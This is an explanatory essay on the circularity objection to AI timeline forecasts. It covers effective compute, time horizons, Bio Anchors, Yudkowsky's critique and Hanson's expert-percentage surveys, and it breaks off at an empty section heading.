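# Whether estimates of remaining research can forecast AI timelines without circularity

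## How a timeline forecast is built

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. It is a probability distribution over dates, so a forecaster who gives 2040 as a headline figure usually means that there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2040. Officials, investors and AI companies plan around such forecasts, which have changed a lot in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. It reports that the median on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

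Pooled predictions of that kind aren't based on a shared line of reasoning. Other forecasts come from an explicit model, in which the forecaster estimates how far AI still has to go and how fast it is progressing, then calculates the date. The result may be no better than a well-informed guess, but anyone who doubts it can identify which estimate they think is wrong.

### The milestones

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though writers define the threshold differently, and Sarma and colleagues require only most economically valuable work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which can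 lag behind the abilities that define AGI. American factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before their sector as a whole became more productive. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag for AI may be much shorter.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date more than any disagreement about technology. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable because automating labour also requires businesses to install the machines. The wording probably explains some of the gap too, since Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

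### The units

Forecasters need a unit to measure how far AI has to go, and many forecasting models use effective compute. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training computation is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Efficiency rises as researchers find methods and data that reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a company triples its training computation and its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

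The unit is flawed because it treats a better method as saving the same factor of compute at every scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a counterexample. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Efficiency measured on small models can therefore mislead a forecaster about models many orders of magnitude larger.

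A second unit, the time horizon, measures ability more directly. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long experts take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by hiring professionals to do them. It then fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, this was about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, not the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's. METR warns that its present tasks give unreliable values above 16 hours.

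Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at an AI company. At an uplift of two, an engineer does in one week what used to take two weeks.

### The common equation

Whatever the unit, the structure is the same. The requirement is the total that the milestone demands, and the remaining distance *R* is the requirement minus what developers have already achieved. If *r*(*t*) is the rate of progress at time *t*, the milestone arrives at the date *T* when accumulated progress equals the remaining distance:

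$$\int_{\text{now}}^{T} r(t)\,dt = R$$

At a steady rate the wait is simply *R* divided by *r*.

Most of the quantities that matter in AI grow by multiplication, so forecasters measure the distance in logarithms. Suppose effective compute stands at *C* today and grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it has reached *C* times *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to the requirement and taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait:

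$$t = \frac{\log(\text{requirement}/\text{present level})}{\log g}$$

With base-ten logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still to cross, and the denominator is the number that developers cross in a year.

Bio Anchors, for example, is a 2020 forecast that based its compute requirement on biology. In his essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander puts the gap to that requirement at twelve orders of magnitude. Using measurements by Epoch AI, he estimates that physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year.

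If algorithms stopped improving, only the 3.6-fold annual growth would remain. The base-10 logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, so developers would cross 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and need 21.6 years to cross all twelve. At 10.7-fold growth, they cross 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and need 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, the slower rate leads to the early 2040s and the faster rate to the early 2030s. The table adds a shorter distance for comparison.

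| Growth per year | Wait for twelve orders of magnitude | Wait for two orders of magnitude | Shift in the date from a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

An error in the requirement shifts the forecast by a fixed number of years, however far away the milestone is, while an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait in proportion. Over twelve orders of magnitude, mistaking 10.7-fold annual growth for 3.6-fold makes the forecast almost ten years too late. At the slower rate, a forecaster would have to misjudge the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 to be equally far off. Over two orders of magnitude, a tenfold error in the requirement amounts to half the wait. Errors in the requirement therefore matter more, relative to the time left, as the milestone gets closer.

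Errors in the requirement can also be larger than tenfold. Epoch AI's review of timeline models gives the range of the Bio Anchors estimates as 10^24 to 10^52 operations. That range spans 28 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 27 years even at the faster rate.

The short formula assumes that *g* is constant, but the integral allows it to change. If progress runs at 0.556 orders of magnitude a year for ten years and then doubles in speed, the first decade covers 5.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude and the remaining 6.4 take another 5.8 years. The total is 15.8 years, instead of 21.6 at a constant speed. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the timeline in this way, while a shortage of money or chips would lengthen it.

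To turn a single date into a timeline, the forecaster replaces each fixed input with a range of values and their probabilities, then works out how the uncertainty carries through to the date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets the user adjust four inputs: investment in training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. It combines them to give a probability for each year. The spread of dates depends on the spread of the inputs. For example, if a forecaster holds growth at 10.7-fold a year and gives the compute requirement a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the date has a standard deviation of 2.9 years.

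### Measuring the rate

Researchers can measure the past rate of progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. The same report cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Computation is easier to track than efficiency because researchers can calculate it from the chips used and the training time. To estimate efficiency gains, they commonly pick a level of performance, find the successive models that reached it, and measure how fast the required computation fell.

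*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets at efficiency from another side. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the training computation and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms, and let *ε* be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when computation rises by one per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Then

$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{d\log Y}{dt} - \frac{d\log C}{dt}$$

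The first term on the right is the growth in effective compute that would explain the observed growth in time horizons. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the contribution of algorithms, about 3.5-fold a year. The weak point is *ε*, which is based on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions) is included, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide because companies often keep their training computation private and because models soon score too close to the maximum on benchmarks for these to be used in long comparisons.

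With computation growing fivefold a year, the two ends of that interval imply that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would then take twelve years at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Researchers can measure the rate, but their estimates are still very uncertain.

Past rates of progress are also an imperfect guide to future ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on its index of general capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Its author expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets.

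In November 2026, AP reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

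Companies have begun to publish some measurements. OpenAI released a curve of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders can extrapolate these curves, but the curves don't show how low the loss would have to fall before a model counted as AGI.

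### Setting the requirement

Nobody can measure the compute requirement until some system reaches the milestone, whereas a forecaster who predicts fivefold growth in computation can check the prediction a year later. In *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critic of the Bio Anchors forecast calls estimating the compute that AGI needs "the hard part". Some critics go further and object that nobody can set the requirement without already having a view on when AI will arrive.

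Forecasters have tried five main ways round the difficulty:

- They judge what share of the way researchers have already covered, for example what fraction of the necessary insights they have found.
- They estimate the research-years left, meaning how long human researchers would need without help from AI.
- They take a quantity of computing power from nature, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, as a stand-in for what training would need.
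- They leave the requirement unstated and work from base rates, deriving a chance of success per year from the length of the search so far.
- They pick a milestone on a scale that someone already measures, such as a time horizon of one month, and extend the trend until it gets there.

This choice greatly affects the forecast. Among the older models that Epoch AI reviewed, the median date was 2052 for Bio Anchors, after 2100 for a model that used base rates, and after the year 3000 for one that counted insights.

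## The circularity objection and its three forms

Every model of this kind needs an estimate of how much research remains before AGI, which nobody can measure until AGI exists. Critics suspect that the estimate comes from an intuition about when AGI will arrive, because forecasters find a larger figure more plausible the further away they think AGI is. If they are right, dividing the estimate by the rate of progress turns that intuition back into a date and makes it look more precise without adding evidence.

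The circularity objection takes three forms. The first is that a forecaster may have worked out how much research is needed from a date already in mind. The second is that a forecaster may have begun with honest estimates and then adjusted them until the date looked reasonable. The third is that a forecaster who did neither may still be unable to learn how much research is needed, because past progress shows how fast the field is moving but not how far it has to go. A more careful forecaster could avoid the first two problems, but care alone doesn't solve the third.

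### Working backwards from a date

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 already believes AGI will arrive in 2040 and thinks effective compute grows tenfold a year. Over those fourteen years, effective compute would grow by fourteen orders of magnitude. If the forecaster enters fourteen as the remaining distance, the resulting forecast is 2040, and someone who already believed in 2060 would get 2060 by the same method.

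A forecaster who tries to judge how much work is left and finds little evidence may, without realizing it, base the estimate on a sense of when the work will be finished.

Starting from a date is harmless if the writer admits it. *AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might develop over a few years. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's overall timeline was similar to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. That is a sensible way to choose a date for a scenario, but it means the scenario, however detailed, is no extra evidence for the date.

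### Adjusting the parameters

A model with several uncertain inputs can produce the same date from many combinations of values. For example, a distance of 12 orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and so does a distance of 24 at 0.8 a year. A forecaster who is comfortable with 30 years, and who can defend a wide range for both inputs, can easily choose values that produce it.

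The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this charge in 2021 against Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which had a median of about 2050. His essay is written as a dialogue. When an imaginary defender explains that the forecast includes a rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky's character answers that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" made it possible to hit thirty years so exactly.

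Thirty years matters because of Platt's Law, the half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI about thirty years ahead. In the abstract of a 1993 speech, Vernor Vinge predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Cotra's median was thirty years after 2020. If forecasters give the same interval in every decade, it probably reflects what sounds reasonable to an audience.

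Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, disputed that past forecasts fit the law. Matthew Barnett had collected these forecasts and judged that they broadly did. Karnofsky thought a trend line through the same data would lie some way from the thirty-year line and would have predicted a longer wait than Cotra's. He also noted that people drew different conclusions from Bio Anchors. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less based on their own reading of it.

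That range is evidence against Platt's Law, since readers can use the same model and arrive at 15 years or 40 instead of 30. But it does little to answer the charge about parameters, because it suggests that much of the result depends on each reader's own assumptions. Later forecasts have weakened the law further, with the Metaculus median mentioned earlier falling from about 50 years away in 2020 to about 7 in early 2026.

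Karnofsky also considered a milder version of the complaint, that "a few decades" is suspiciously close to what forecasters have always said. He replied that, on his own view of timelines, a few decades had been a good answer for the last few decades. He found the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive, given that most people then ignored the subject. But he was judging other forecasts by his own, which had a median of around 2060, and a reader who doubted that date would have no reason to accept his judgments. A constant thirty-year forecast is also right only once. If AGI arrives in 2040, a thirty-year forecast made in 2010 was correct, but the same forecast made in 1980 was thirty years too early.

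Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although many of Cotra's assumptions held up. Much of the error came from the figure for algorithmic progress. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued less charitably that social pressure had more or less settled the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other parameter would have shifted to keep the date respectable. The commenter accused Cotra of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra later shortened her timeline in line with general opinion and attributed the change largely to thinking and talking with people, not to events.

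Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust. She had only one study of algorithmic progress to draw on, and even if she had rounded its figure the other way, her date would still have been far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's own update listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. In 2020, a reasonable variant of the model could therefore have produced an earlier date.

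The rejoinder shows that Cotra had choices, but not that the resulting date influenced them. The commenter admitted that the social-pressure explanation is worryingly hard to falsify. A forecaster can prevent this kind of dispute by recording the parameters before seeing the result. Without such a record, readers can only check whether each parameter has support that doesn't depend on the date.

### An unknown total

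Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't require anyone to have adjusted anything. He treats the arrival of AGI as the product of three factors:

- The computing power available over time, which people can graph and which has grown fairly steadily.
- Knowledge of algorithms and of how thinking works, which also grows but is much harder to measure.
- The function that links the two, meaning how much computing power it takes to build AGI at a given level of knowledge. Yudkowsky holds that we know almost nothing about this.

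In symbols, let *C*(*t*) be the computing power available at time *t*, *K*(*t*) the state of knowledge, and *F*(*K*) the computing power that AGI requires for someone with knowledge *K*. AGI becomes possible at the first date *T* for which

$$C(T) \ge F(K(T))$$

Better knowledge lowers *F* while *C* keeps rising, so Yudkowsky expects the two lines to cross eventually. A forecaster needs to know the height of *F* as well as its slope to predict when they will cross. Yudkowsky compares a forecaster who studies only the growth of computing power to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

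He makes the same point with a joke. Suppose it were a law of nature that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't work out the date of destruction without knowing today's minimum.

A little probability theory shows how general the problem is. Let *r* be the rate of progress and *Q* the total that AGI requires. For any total that researchers haven't yet reached,

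$$P(\text{progress so far}\mid r, Q) = P(\text{progress so far}\mid r)$$

Steady progress gives no evidence about whether the total is large or small until researchers reach the smaller total, because both predict the same progress up to that point. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to totals of 20 and 40 units, and treats the total as independent of the rate. Researchers then complete 10 units in ten years. Both totals predicted this equally well, so the odds remain equal, and the remaining wait at that rate is either 10 or 30 years. Another ten years of steady progress would show which total is right, but only because AGI would by then either have arrived or not.

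Passing a proposed total without reaching AGI is therefore informative. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2010. They did so in 2008 and nobody had AGI, which ruled out the simplest reading of his forecast. The formula applies only to evidence about speed, so other kinds of evidence could also change the odds. For example, AI systems would be more likely to begin doing a large share of the work that defines AGI if little research remained than if a lot did.

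Karnofsky replies that Bio Anchors needs only an upper limit on the unknown function. If some brute-force method would work and will be affordable by a certain date, then by that date somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. A rough upper limit is easier to support than an exact requirement, though Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force method would work at all. Whether brains and evolution can provide such a limit is a separate dispute.

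Yudkowsky has not stayed completely agnostic. In the 2021 dialogue, the defender protests that an estimate can't be both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has some merit, and separates his claim that the method provides very little information about timing from his own view that the resulting dates are too late. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) revived the dispute by arguing that Open Philanthropy had let badly founded timelines steer its funding. In the comments, he summarized his old reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", with a remark about direction added only for people who insisted on one.

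Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, including in an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The bet shows how hard it is to hold no view about the total, though it doesn't refute the three-factor argument. Anyone who has to bet or plan acts on some distribution, even if they don't write it down.

### Ideas that nobody can count

Some researchers think the missing ingredient is ideas, which are harder to count than arithmetic operations. Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025), in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argue over this in writing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's case runs as follows:

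1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before looking at any evidence, we should think general intelligence is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be fairly uninformed about how much is missing, leaning somewhat towards shorter timelines.
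5. Someone who is uninformed should spread their probability over many years, which means a long timeline.

He thinks impressive AI systems don't easily overturn the third step. When a language model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we should conclude partly that the model is more general than we thought, and partly that the task needed less general intelligence than we thought. He calls the second conclusion the missing update. He also doubts that extra effort helps much, because most researchers never have the kind of idea required.

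Abram Demski accepts that more ideas are needed but expects them to be much easier. He objects to the second step because bridges become far more likely once people are trying to build them, and the step's reasoning would also prove that bridges are always a long way off. He also rejects the idea that progress depends on rare genius. Programmers often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding several small improvements, and AI researchers can try an idea and quickly see whether it works. Benson-Tilsen prefers the history of great ideas as the relevant precedent, and Demski asks why it shouldn't be recent AI progress.

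Demski compares his disagreement with Benson-Tilsen to one between two people watching water rise exponentially behind a dam. The water is now several feet high. One person thinks it may soon overflow, and the other replies that the top of the dam is very high. Measuring the water more accurately won't settle this. Demski admits the comparison is imperfect, because he and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what counts as the water level.

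The fifth step does not follow securely from the fourth, because ignorance about how much work remains implies a long timeline only under some probability distributions. Suppose that between 1 and 100 units of work remain and researchers complete one unit a year. If every number of units is equally likely, the median wait is about 50 years and the chance of finishing within five years is 4%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that 1 to 10 units has the same probability as 10 to 100, the median is 10 years and the chance of finishing within five is 35%. Either distribution could describe a person who has no idea how much work is left.

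Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. He understood Demski to give AGI by 2030 about a 60% chance. The illustration doesn't explain either figure, but it shows that ignorance alone doesn't require either one. Demski needs evidence that the missing ideas are few or easy, and Benson-Tilsen needs evidence that they are many or hard. Declining to count the missing ideas doesn't avoid the circularity objection, because a long timeline still assumes something about how many there are.

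### Why the equation is not circular

The conclusion of any valid argument is already implicit in its premises. If a train has 300 kilometres to go and travels at 100 kilometres an hour, those two figures imply that it will arrive in three hours. A passenger still learns something from this calculation if the distance came from a map. But if the passenger got the distance by multiplying the train's speed by the time left on the timetable, the calculation only gives back the timetable's figure and can't show whether the train is late.

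Timeline models have the same structure. If *t* is the wait, the steady-rate equation is *t* = *R*/*r*, and any two of its quantities determine the third. The reasoning is circular if a forecaster calculates *R* from an assumed date, then calculates the date from that *R* and presents the result as support for the date. So the charge of circularity concerns where the forecaster got *R*, and there is a simple way to test it.

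Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 14 years and explains that 14 units of work remain, at one unit a year. New measurements then show that the rate is two units a year. If the forecaster keeps the estimate of 14 units, the wait falls to seven years, and the model has content because a discovery about the rate changed the forecast. If the forecaster instead raises the estimate to 28 units, the wait is still 14 years, and the forecaster was only using the model to restate the date.

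Forecasters faced much the same choice after the recent speed-up in Epoch AI's capability index. But the test works only if the unit stays the same size. Someone who defines a unit as one year of progress at the current pace can keep the same estimate of the wait however fast that pace turns out to be, and nobody could detect this from the arithmetic.

Both forecasters began with identical numbers, and they differ in which belief has its own support. The one who moved to seven years had a belief about the distance that didn't depend on the rate. In Bayesian terms,

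$$P(R\mid r)=P(R)$$

and learning *r* therefore changes the distribution of *t*. The other forecaster had a belief about the date that didn't depend on the rate, so that

$$P(t\mid r)=P(t)$$

and learning *r* can change only *R*. Two people can publish the same median, inputs and spread while holding these opposite views. Readers find out which they hold only when one of the inputs changes.

Real forecasters often have some evidence about both. Suppose that they express their uncertainty as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that their evidence about the distance is separate from their evidence about the date. After learning the rate, they should settle on

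$$\log t = w\,\log\frac{R_0}{r} + (1-w)\,\log t_0$$

Here *R*₀ is the distance suggested by evidence about the distance, *t*₀ is the wait suggested by evidence about the date, and *w* is the weight on the distance. If the forecaster is equally unsure of both, *w* is one half. If the forecaster's standard deviation is three times as large for the distance as for the date, *w* is one tenth. The table shows the effect of doubling the rate in the example.

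| Weight on evidence about the distance | New wait | Distance the forecaster now believes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 14 units |
| 1/2 | 9.9 years | 19.8 units |
| 1/10 | 13.1 years | 26.1 units |
| 0 | 14 years | 28 units |

Raising the distance after a rise in the rate is therefore not always a sign of cheating. A forecaster with good outside evidence for the date can reasonably conclude that the task must be larger than it seemed. But the forecaster must then show readers that evidence, and cannot also cite the model as a second, independent reason to believe the date. When knowledge of the distance is very poor, as in the third row, a faster rate hardly moves the forecast, which depends almost entirely on whatever was used to set *t*₀.

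### What modellers concede

People who build and use these models acknowledge that intuition shapes them. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Cotra explains why she treats her result as a rough central estimate, neither cautious nor aggressive, and admits to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more transparent analysis would handle separately. Karnofsky adds that he and Cotra both tend to push their dates later because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something so dramatic. This adjustment changes the date directly and is not based on any measurement of distance or rate.

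Kokotajlo gave a similar account in the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's 2025 post. He recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, its users didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he found cause and effect hard to separate. He agreed that people generally have a strong tendency to fit models to their intuitions. He regards a model as a way to express, refine and sometimes change intuitions, which still play a central part, and he promised to emphasize this more in future releases.

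Kokotajlo's memory of his own reasoning can't settle which came first. He didn't take his date from Cotra's model unaltered, since it is twenty years from her median. The difference came from the parameters he changed, so the evidence for 2030 is only as good as the evidence for each change.

Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disagreed about how far such a model should move someone's beliefs. One called forecasting from computing power the worst method except for all the others. This commenter conceded that the case for it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", but argued that someone with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot after meeting an argument with some connection to reality. Another replied that weak arguments exist for every possible date, so finding one for a particular year is hardly surprising, whether or not AGI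 is coming that year, and should barely change anyone's mind.

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. How far a model's output should shift a forecast depends on how much more likely that output would be if the date were right than if it were wrong. Someone who gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2040 has odds of one to four. If a model pointing to 2040 is four times as likely to appear in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, the odds become even and the chance rises to 50%. If the ratio is 1.2, the chance rises to 23%. If the modeller would have adjusted the parameters to reach 2040 in either world, the ratio is one and the chance stays at 20%, even if the report is long and careful.

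A model can still be useful when all its inputs are guesses, because it can reveal contradictions between them. Suppose a person believes that effective compute will grow tenfold a year, that AGI needs eight more orders of magnitude, and that AGI will arrive as soon as the compute is there but not before 2050. The first two beliefs imply a wait of eight years, which from the end of 2026 means 2034. To keep 2050, the person must accept that growth will average only a third of an order of magnitude a year, that about 24 orders of magnitude remain, or that something other than compute will cause the delay. Each of these claims gives other people more to examine than a bare date. The model can't show which one is right, and it can't correct guesses that are all wrong but consistent with each other.

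## Estimating the research that remains

Most estimates of the remaining research come from AI researchers or people who follow the field closely. Some forecasters ask researchers what share of the way to human level their field has covered. Others list the abilities that AI still lacks and estimate how long people would need to develop each one. Both methods depend on a judgement of how much work is left, but they differ in how much of that judgement a reader can check.

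### Asking experts for a percentage

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, returned to an AI conference in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, at least in the areas that use probability, and that progress hadn't noticeably accelerated. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many times that.

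Until 2017, Robin Hanson asked experts he met how far their fields had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. He asked about each field as people had conceived it at the start of that period, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to go well. The answers, listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), vary widely. One expert thought that research on explanations humans can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance, which implies more than 4,000 years in total at that rate. Another gave 20% for natural language processing, which implies 80 more years. Two thought that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level two decades earlier.

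To get one date from such answers, a forecaster has to decide which field's progress determines it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If human-level AI required every field to reach that level, the slowest field would determine the date.

AI Impacts, a research group, also applied Hanson's method to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Each respondent named a field and the number of years they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance the field had covered in that time, measured from where it stood when they started to roughly human-level ability at its tasks. For *y* years and a fraction *f*, the wait at an unchanged speed is

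$$\text{wait} = \frac{y}{f} - y$$

If a researcher in 2016 had seen 20% of the distance covered in ten years, the rest would take another 40 years at the same rate, with 36 of them remaining in 2020. The table gives the median for each group.

| Who answered | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts Hanson asked, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 years |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey with a usable answer | 107 | 36 years |
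| At least 20 years in their field | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years in their field | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years in their field | 69 | 24 years |
| Gave machine learning or deep learning as a whole as their field | 69 | 32 years |

The last row is the least reliable because AI Impacts counts 69 people who named a broad field and 70 who named a narrow one, a total of 139, which is more than the 107 answers it used.

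Experience makes a large difference to these estimates. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. Acceleration alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose a field's ability doubles every ten years and now stands at 20 on a scale where human level is 100. A researcher who arrived ten years ago saw it rise from 10 to 20, a ninth of the distance to human level, and would predict 80 more years at that pace. One who arrived twenty years ago saw it rise from 5 to 20 and would predict 107. With continued doubling, the field would reach human level in about 23 years, so both predictions are far too late, and the more experienced researcher's has the larger error.

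The constant speed in the formula contradicts the 2016 survey, in which 67% of respondents said that their field was accelerating. Of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point, four saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown.

The same survey asked directly when machines would have human-level intelligence. The median answer was 40 years from 2016, the same date that the percentages imply. This match would be expected if respondents already had a date in mind and chose a percentage to fit it. But the medians can match even if individual respondents' answers don't, and other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results.

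Hanson's choice of evidence has drawn a similar suspicion. His book *The Age of Em* assumes that AI will take a long time unless it comes from copying human brains into software. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over surveys with validated techniques in favour of informal ones that suited his view. Hanson chose them because he wanted the experts' outside view, meaning a forecast based on a field's track record. Researchers know their field's past better than its future. But the percentage of research completed depends on both, because the denominator is all the research needed. Someone who says 5% may agree with someone who says 10% about what the field has achieved, but think the task is twice as large.

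### What 372 years of progress would require

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, attacked the 372-year figure by asking what else would have to continue for 372 years. During the two decades that Hanson's experts were looking back on, the computation available for AI research grew about a thousandfold. If that growth helped the field to cover its 5 or 10%, then anyone who extends the rate of progress also has to extend the growth. Xu did this in four steps:

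1. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If spending on the largest training run keeps pace, it rises by a factor of about 10^5 in 372 years.
2. The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, a given sum would come to buy 10^48 times as much.
3. Together these make the largest training run 10^53 times larger.
4. OpenAI's GPT-3, the frontier model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the run in 2393 would take 10^76.

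That is 24 orders of magnitude above the top of the Bio Anchors range, and more than ordinary computers could perform with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu recognized that prices can't fall so far, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Since evolution produced human brains with vastly less computation, he concluded that progress measured in percentages can't stay steady while its inputs grow like this.

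The shorter estimates give more plausible results. For the 142-year figure, Xu's method gives 10^43 operations, which he thought more arguable but still extremely high. For 36 years, the same growth rates give only about 10^28, which isn't absurd. Xu objected to that figure because the largest training runs had recently been growing tenfold a year, partly because companies were spending much more on them, and nobody could keep that up for thirty years.

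A defender of the long estimates can reply that computation was never the obstacle. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks researchers lack several basic ideas, could accept the 10^76 figure and say that the computation would be wasted without them. Hanson can't easily give this reply, since he has argued that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms. He has also converted his estimate from centuries into doublings of the world economy, about twenty in three centuries, which suggests that he too thinks progress depends more on inputs than on time.

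Xu explained the underlying mistake with a savings account. One dollar growing at 10% a year becomes ten billion dollars in about 241 years. It reaches one billion, a tenth of the goal, after about 217 years. A saver who multiplied 217 by ten would expect the goal to take about 2,170 years in total, but the account needs only 24 more. If the saver counts factors of ten instead, the account is nine tenths of the way at one billion, and dividing 217 by nine tenths gives the correct total of about 241 years.

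"A tenth of the way" and "nine tenths of the way" can therefore describe the same balance. Counting factors of ten works here because the saver knows the interest rate is constant. Researchers who report a percentage haven't said which scale they mean, and may not know. They probably give a lot of weight to the last stretch intuitively. Xu thought most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities far below 90% of the way to human level, although more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had occurred by the time chimpanzees appeared.

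### A finish line that recedes

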